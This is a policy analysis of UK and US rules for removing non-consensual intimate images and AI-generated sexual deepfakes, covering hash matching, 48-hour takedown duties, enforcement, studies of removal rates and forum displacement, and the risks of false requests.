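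Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out the rule. It applies to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It also covers large services at medium risk. These services have to check pictures they already host as well as new ones. Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* describes a parallel measure for large general search engines.

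The rule treats a hash as unverified if nobody confirmed that the image was abusive when it entered the database. StopNCII never sees the pictures, so its hashes seem to be unverified. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform must review the picture. After that, it may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system.

A reviewer can see that a picture is intimate but not whether the woman in it consented. The main evidence that she didn't is that someone submitted the hash, and StopNCII cannot check who that was. A malicious user could hash a sex worker's own advertisements to get them taken down. Ofcom's codes give users a right to appeal, though the sex worker might lose income while she waited.

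The rule also protects victims from careless corrections. If the hash of a woman's picture falsely matches a stranger's beach photograph, the platform should not delete the hash for that reason alone, because a false match has no bearing on whether her own picture is abusive. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more checking where a platform has set its system to catch more copies or relies on unverified hashes. It also advises looking for abusive pictures that the system missed, for example among users' complaints.

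The measures took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Ofcom (2026), a service may use other methods if it can show that they are equally effective, and fines for breaking the underlying legal duties can reach 10% of global annual revenue. Three weeks before the deadline, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme focused on adult sites and instant messaging. But the rule covers only content communicated publicly, so it could apply to a messaging app's public channels but not to the private group chat where a victim's classmates share a fake.

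By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and begun investigating the providers of two adult sites, which it declined to name. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) records that several services were adopting StopNCII's system, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking UK visitors keeps a victim's neighbours there from stumbling on the image, but the image remains available everywhere else.

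### What the victim still has to do

Jess Smith, who works on online safety at Ofcom, told ITV News that victims would need to report an image only once and would not have to trawl the internet. This is true of close copies on services that check the hashes. A cropped copy or a new fake would need another submission, and the victim must find the first image before she can report it.

In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope object that the burden still falls on them. Both say their former partners raped them while they were unconscious and took pictures without their knowledge. Watts calls the measure a start, but says it does not cover women in that position, some of whom now search the internet for pictures that may not exist. She thinks the sites and their moderators should be responsible.

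Her criticism applies just as well to synthetic images. Any woman with a public photograph could be a target without knowing it, so all of them would have to search, and most would find nothing.

Platforms could take over some of this work. Ofcom's rule requires a service that discovers an abusive image to take reasonable steps to add the image's hash to the databases it uses. SWGfL wants to go further and have the hash of any image that one platform confirms as abusive shared with all the others. A single report, or a moderator's discovery, could then protect a woman who didn't know the image existed. Someone would still have to recognise the image as abusive, which is hardest when it is a convincing fake of a private person.

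Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, welcomed Ofcom's decision but wants close monitoring of how companies carry it out. It also wants the government to turn Ofcom's wider guidance on the safety of women and girls into an enforceable code.

### How many uploads it has blocked

Nobody seems to have published a count of the uploads that StopNCII's hashes have blocked. The UK Safer Internet Centre's two million hashed images came from more than 785,000 cases, and the number of images had nearly doubled in a year. These figures measure how many people sought protection, but not how many of the images matched an upload or were synthetic.

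The closest public figure comes from Microsoft, which said in September 2024 that it had acted on nearly 269,000 images in Bing's image search during a trial of StopNCII's hashes. Hickman notes in *Microsoft partners with StopNCII to tackle intimate imagery abuse* that the system also covers AI-generated images. But the 269,000 images were search results, not uploads, and many could have been copies of the same few pictures.

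Even a full count of matches would be hard to interpret. A hash may never match because a blackmailer gave up, or because the picture is spreading on a forum that doesn't check for matches. Platforms could help by reporting how many distinct hashes matched, how many matches reviewers rejected, and how many copies the system missed but users reported. Ofcom's rule already requires services to review the performance of their matching at least every six months and keep a written record, so Ofcom could ask for these figures and publish the totals.

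## Removal on request under the laws of 2025 and 2026

Hash matching covers only the platforms that have joined a scheme. On any other platform, a victim has to ask for the image to be removed. Since 19 May 2026, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required most platforms to comply within 48 hours. The Act also made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent. It is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service for minors.

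### What a request must contain

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material their users post. It also applies to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

The person in the picture, or someone she has authorised, sends the platform a written request. It needs her signature, which can be electronic, her contact details, and enough information to find the picture, such as a link. It must also include a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this. She doesn't need an account on the platform, according to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty.

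The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. Weekends count toward the 48 hours under the Act, so if a request arrives at 9 p.m. on Friday, the platform has until 9 p.m. on Sunday. A request without a signature or a usable link is not valid and does not start the 48-hour period.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The FTC tells platforms that victims do not have to report duplicates. The Act does not define "reasonable efforts", and the word "identical" limits the duty. A cropped or captioned copy is not identical in the ordinary sense, and neither is a second nudify edit of the same photograph. A platform would find a recompressed copy with a perceptual hash but not by comparing exact files, and the Act does not specify which method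 is required.

It also doesn't require platforms to block later uploads of the same picture. The FTC only suggests that platforms hash the pictures they remove and share the hashes with StopNCII.

### Whether she must show that the image is fake

A woman requesting removal does not have to say whether a camera or software made the picture, and the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) describes the removal duty as covering images "real or fake". If she doesn't want to discuss whose body is in the picture, she can leave that out, which is what Keren-Paz wanted for privacy claims.

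A platform could still argue that the duty excludes fakes, but the argument looks weak. The Act takes its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law that lets people sue over leaked images. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes the 2022 law's application to fakes as unsettled. However, the Act defines a "digital forgery" as one type of intimate visual depiction, which makes sense only if the broader term includes fakes.

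The definition of a digital forgery, like the one in the pending DEFIANCE Act, requires that a reasonable viewer be unable to tell the picture from an authentic one. This requirement applies to the crime of publishing a forgery, but the section on removal never uses the term "digital forgery." Read literally, the removal duty therefore also covers a crude fake if it shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, also finds that the removal system may reach more content than the criminal part.

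A visible label could therefore help the man who posts a fake defend himself in court, although the woman pictured can demand its removal with or without a label. If he stamps "AI" across a nude, he can argue that any reasonable viewer would have known it was fake. Unlike the DEFIANCE Act, the Take It Down Act has no clause that rules this argument out. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, cites a survey in which seven of 20 nudify apps watermarked their pictures and sold the watermark's removal at the highest subscription tier. If the watermark makes the fakery obvious, someone who posts the free, watermarked version may have a defence that a customer who paid to remove the watermark lacks.

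The Act also protects platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith, where the circumstances make "unlawful publishing" apparent. Publishing an obvious fake may not be unlawful under the Act, so this protection is a little less certain for crude and labelled images. The uncertainty probably matters little in practice, since most platforms' own rules let them remove such images.

The larger gap is in what counts as intimate. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, describes the coverage as narrow, limited to exposed genitals and similar nudity, sexual fluids, and sexual acts. Bikini pictures made by Grok would fall outside it, as would the pictures of Al-Khatahtbeh in lingerie or without her hijab. The firm also considers protection uncertain for people whose bodies appear without their faces. This includes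 performers whose bodies are used in face-swapped videos.

### Who enforces the deadline

A platform that does not reasonably comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make one. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, September 2026) directs people there once 48 hours have passed. Only platforms can take a picture down, not the FTC, according to Military Consumer, a US government site for service members.

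Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, Discord and Snapchat, according to Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement*. In the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, he asked them to give each request an identifying number and tell people whether the picture had been removed and, if not, why.

The FTC then warned 12 nudify websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC's *TIDA Nudify Warning Letter Template* (2026), dated 20 May, alleges that the recipient's site has no removal process and asks the operator to reply within 48 hours. The letter is not a formal finding. The agency does not appear to have sued or settled with any company under the Act by early December.

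Twelve is a small share of the 181 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted. A removal form on such a site would help few victims, because the site hands the picture to a customer, who posts it somewhere else. The letters make more sense as a way to put pressure on the operators.

A victim whose request a platform ignores can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives her no express right to sue. If she sued anyway, she would face Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Louk finds that the majority view is probably that Section 230 no longer protects platforms from the FTC, but that platforms could still invoke it against victims' lawsuits.

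One argument for the majority view is that Section 230 has an exception for section 223 of the Communications Act, and Louk describes the removal duty as part of section 223. This argument is weakened by the fact that only the criminal part of the Take It Down Act amends section 223, and the removal duty is a separate provision. A court might still adopt the majority view by reasoning that Congress would not have told the FTC to enforce a duty that an older law made unenforceable.

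### Britain's 48-hour duty

Britain has adopted the same time limit. An amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill requires platforms to act within 48 hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The bill has since received Royal Assent, as Mortimer reports in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. The Act also requires hashing non-consensual intimate images, sharing the hashes across the industry, and keeping a register of confirmed images.

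Royal Assent makes a bill law, but its provisions often take effect later. For example, the Act that made it an offence to create a fake intimate image in England and Wales received assent in June 2025, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. It is unclear whether the 48-hour duty has started, so a victim in Britain cannot assume that platforms already have to meet it. Ofcom's hash-matching rules apply now, but they set no such deadline for answering removal requests.

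The register is meant to deal with sites that refuse to remove images, a problem the American Act does not address. In Britain, child abuse images and terrorist material can be blocked even if the host won't delete them. SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline wanted the same treatment for intimate images of adults, which cannot be blocked in this way. Ministers at first rejected almost all of a parliamentary committee's recommendations on the subject. The agreement they reached by April 2026 includes an evaluation of how best to remove the images on the register, which is less than a promise to block them.

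### How X answered reports in 2024

Before the American law, the outcome of a report could depend on which form the victim filled in. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude images of five people who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects a platform from copyright claims if it removes material promptly after a notice.

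X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks it removed none of the images reported as nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them. The pictures were of the same kind, so the obvious explanation for the difference is the legal consequence of ignoring a copyright report.

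Copyright is a poor remedy for victims of fakes. A woman owns the copyright in a photograph she took herself, but the fake may be based on someone else's picture of her. She also has to put her full name and address in the notice. American law generally gives no copyright to a picture that software produced without a human author, so X is unlikely to have examined the researchers' claims carefully. It acted quickly because it did not have to decide whether the claims were valid.

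The audit describes past conditions, because X now risks penalties for ignoring either kind of report. It covered one platform, and the researchers deliberately kept the number of views low. Anyone repeating it under the new law will also need a different design. A valid request has to come from the person in the picture or someone acting for them, and the five women and men in this study did not exist, so researchers would need volunteers willing to have AI nudes of themselves online for a couple of days.

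### What a 94% removal rate measures

The Revenge Porn Helpline has a much better record. According to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Report*, its staff reported 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and another 4,165 from older cases. Platforms had removed more than 94% of them by the time of the report. If that rate covers both groups, fewer than about 1,500 images were still up.

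It is unfair to compare the helpline's 94% removal rate with X's 0% on nudity reports, because the helpline's staff do this work every day and report to many kinds of site. The 94% is also weak evidence about fakes, because the helpline gives no separate removal rate for them. Only 63 reports in 2025 concerned the sharing of synthetic images, against 4,390 direct contacts overall. Mortimer thinks the 63 greatly understates the problem, because people who make fakes are often seeking approval from their peers, and the women in the pictures may never find out.

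More important, the rate counts pictures that somebody found and reported. If *c* is the share of all copies that reach the helpline's list and *r* is the share of those that platforms remove, the share of copies that disappear is

*S* = *c* × *r*.

If a fake exists in 50 places and the victim finds 20 of them, removing 95% of those 20 takes down 19 copies, or 38% of the total. Nobody knows the value of *c* for any victim, because unreported copies don't appear in the records.

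New copies also keep appearing. The average number online at any time is roughly the number posted per day multiplied by the number of days each one stays up:

*N* = *λ* × (*D* + *R*),

where *λ* is new copies per day, *D* is the time it takes someone to find a copy, and *R* is the time from report to removal. Suppose one copy appears each day and takes 30 days to find. If platforms need three weeks to respond, about 51 copies are online at once. A 48-hour limit cuts this to 32. If hash matching blocked four in five of the new copies, so that one appeared every five days, the number would fall to about six. A deadline shortens only *R*, and for a woman who has to search for the pictures herself, *D* may be far longer.

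The helpline's records show roughly where the copies are. General pornography sites accounted for 26.8% of the locations, which Mortimer takes as a sign of how often people copy the same images from site to site. Private channels such as email, WhatsApp and direct messages made up 19.6%, Instagram's public pages 8.4% and X 6.2%. The FTC includes messaging apps among the services that must comply, but a victim outside a group chat may be unable to identify the message containing the image, and a company that cannot read encrypted messages cannot search them for copies.

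The platforms that refuse the helpline's requests are mostly overseas. American law also has trouble reaching overseas operators, as Louk shows with the case of a New Jersey teenager. A classmate used the website Clothoff to make nudes from her Instagram photographs and shared them on Snapchat. The authorities brought no charges, partly because the classmate and witnesses would not hand over their devices. She sued him, and in October 2025 she also sued the site's alleged operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. She alleges that people in Belarus run it under false names.

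Public lawyers have had more success. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 nudify sites, and a year later most were no longer accessible. Two agreed to close permanently. Louk works in that office, so he has some interest in the conclusion that governments should lead, but the closures are documented. The sites' customers may have gone elsewhere.

### What happened after a large forum closed

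MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The site blamed a service provider that had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened on three other forums over the 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025. They named 4chan but withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors.

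The researchers needed an estimate of how busy the deepfake sections would have been without the two events. They built one from other pornographic sections of the same forum, which the events should not have affected. In this method, called synthetic control, software picks weights for the other sections so that their combined activity follows the deepfake section's as closely as possible before the event. The weekly effect is then the gap

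*G* = *Y* − (*w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ),

where *Y* is activity in the deepfake section, each *X* is activity in another section, and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1.

To judge whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation as if each of the other sections had been the one affected. They then ranked all the sections by how much larger their gaps became after the event. The p-value is the affected section's rank divided by the number of sections. On Website A, that section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

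| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap after the events | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
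| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The safest conclusion is that the closure and the vote did not reduce activity on these forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute the growth to the closure and the vote, which seems less certain. Activity on Website A began to pull ahead in mid-March, weeks before the vote. They suggest users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. Its p-value of 0.100 is the lowest possible with ten sections, so the test could not have produced strong evidence.

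A simpler explanation is that AI image tools improved and spread throughout 2025, so deepfake sections might have outgrown sections for other kinds of pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The researchers also did not follow individual users from one site to another, so they only inferred that users moved. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag could include pictures of people who do not exist.

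Earlier cases still make displacement plausible. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. After Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018 and two large advertising sites closed, advertising on offshore sites rose within months.

The researchers labelled the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86.1% asked for synthetic sexual images. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three forums, but their data end almost eight months before the removal duty began in May 2026. The study can therefore only measure the effect of the threat of enforcement, not the effect of the 48-hour rule itself.

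### False requests and lawful pictures

A system that removes pictures without proof can also remove ones that should stay up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the Take It Down Act has no safeguards against frivolous or bad-faith requests and that 48 hours is too short for a small site to check them. It also expects platforms to rely on automated filters that flag lawful material. Unlike the DMCA, the Act does not require some statements to be made under penalty of perjury or let a user contest a removal with a counter-notice.

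Platforms also have a financial incentive to remove pictures without checking. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) observes that they have immunity when they remove a picture but not when they refuse. If *q* is the chance that a request is genuine, refusing it without checking exposes the platform to an expected penalty of up to *q* × $53,088. Even if only one request in a hundred were genuine, that would be about $531, more than almost any single post is worth to a platform. The true figure is lower because the FTC has to find out about the refusal and decide to act, but wrongly removing a post costs the platform almost nothing.

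Politicians could try to take advantage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes President Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too". The removal rule covers only intimate images, so a platform could legally reject a politician's usual complaint, such as one about an unflattering clothed photograph. A satirical drawing of a naked president is a harder case, because the rule doesn't require an image to look realistic. This helps victims of crude fakes, but it might also help the president get the drawing removed.

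News photographs raise a similar difficulty. The criminal part of the Act exempts matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal part has neither exemption. A woman who protested topless could ask a platform to take down a journalist's picture of her even though publishing it was not a crime. Louk mentions such a photograph as a possible edge case, but expects most bans on intimate deepfakes to survive. He notes that the supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois upheld their states' laws against sharing authentic intimate images. But those rulings concerned punishment after a trial, so they do not resolve the EFF's complaint about removal without any hearing.

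A better reply is that wrongly removing a lawful nude is easier to undo than wrongly leaving up a fake. The person who posted the nude can usually restore it later, whereas a fake that stays up for two weeks while moderators investigate can spread too widely to remove. This argument is persuasive for most posts, but less so for a sex worker whose income depends on pictures that someone else has reported in her name. Congress could protect her without slowing removal by adding a quick appeal after the picture comes down and a penalty for signing a false request.

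### Where a provenance signal could help

The duty to remove an image is the same whether it is real or fake, so a provenance mark cannot make a request more valid. Platforms might handle requests about marked images first, but that would delay requests from women whose real photographs have leaked or whose fakes came from tools that add no mark. Since the 48-hour limit applies to every request, the order should depend on something else, such as how fast the image is spreading.

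Marks could be more useful in an appeal. Suppose a platform removes a man's post and he insists that the woman posed for the picture and agreed to its publication. A watermark from an image generator, or the clothed photograph the fake came from, would undermine his claim that she posed. Neither would settle the case if he claimed instead that she had commissioned the image, as some people who sell AI pictures of themselves do. A platform should never treat a missing mark as support for his claim.

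Provenance may be most useful in practice for finding copies. PDQ often fails to match cropped copies, but a mark from the Watermark Anything Model can survive cropping. If a generator gave every picture its own key, a platform could read the key from the reported image and search its uploads for the same one. A key shared by every picture from the same tool would instead match millions of unrelated images. The platform would need access to the generator company's watermark reader. The Act would not oblige it to remove a cropped copy, but its own rules would probably let it.
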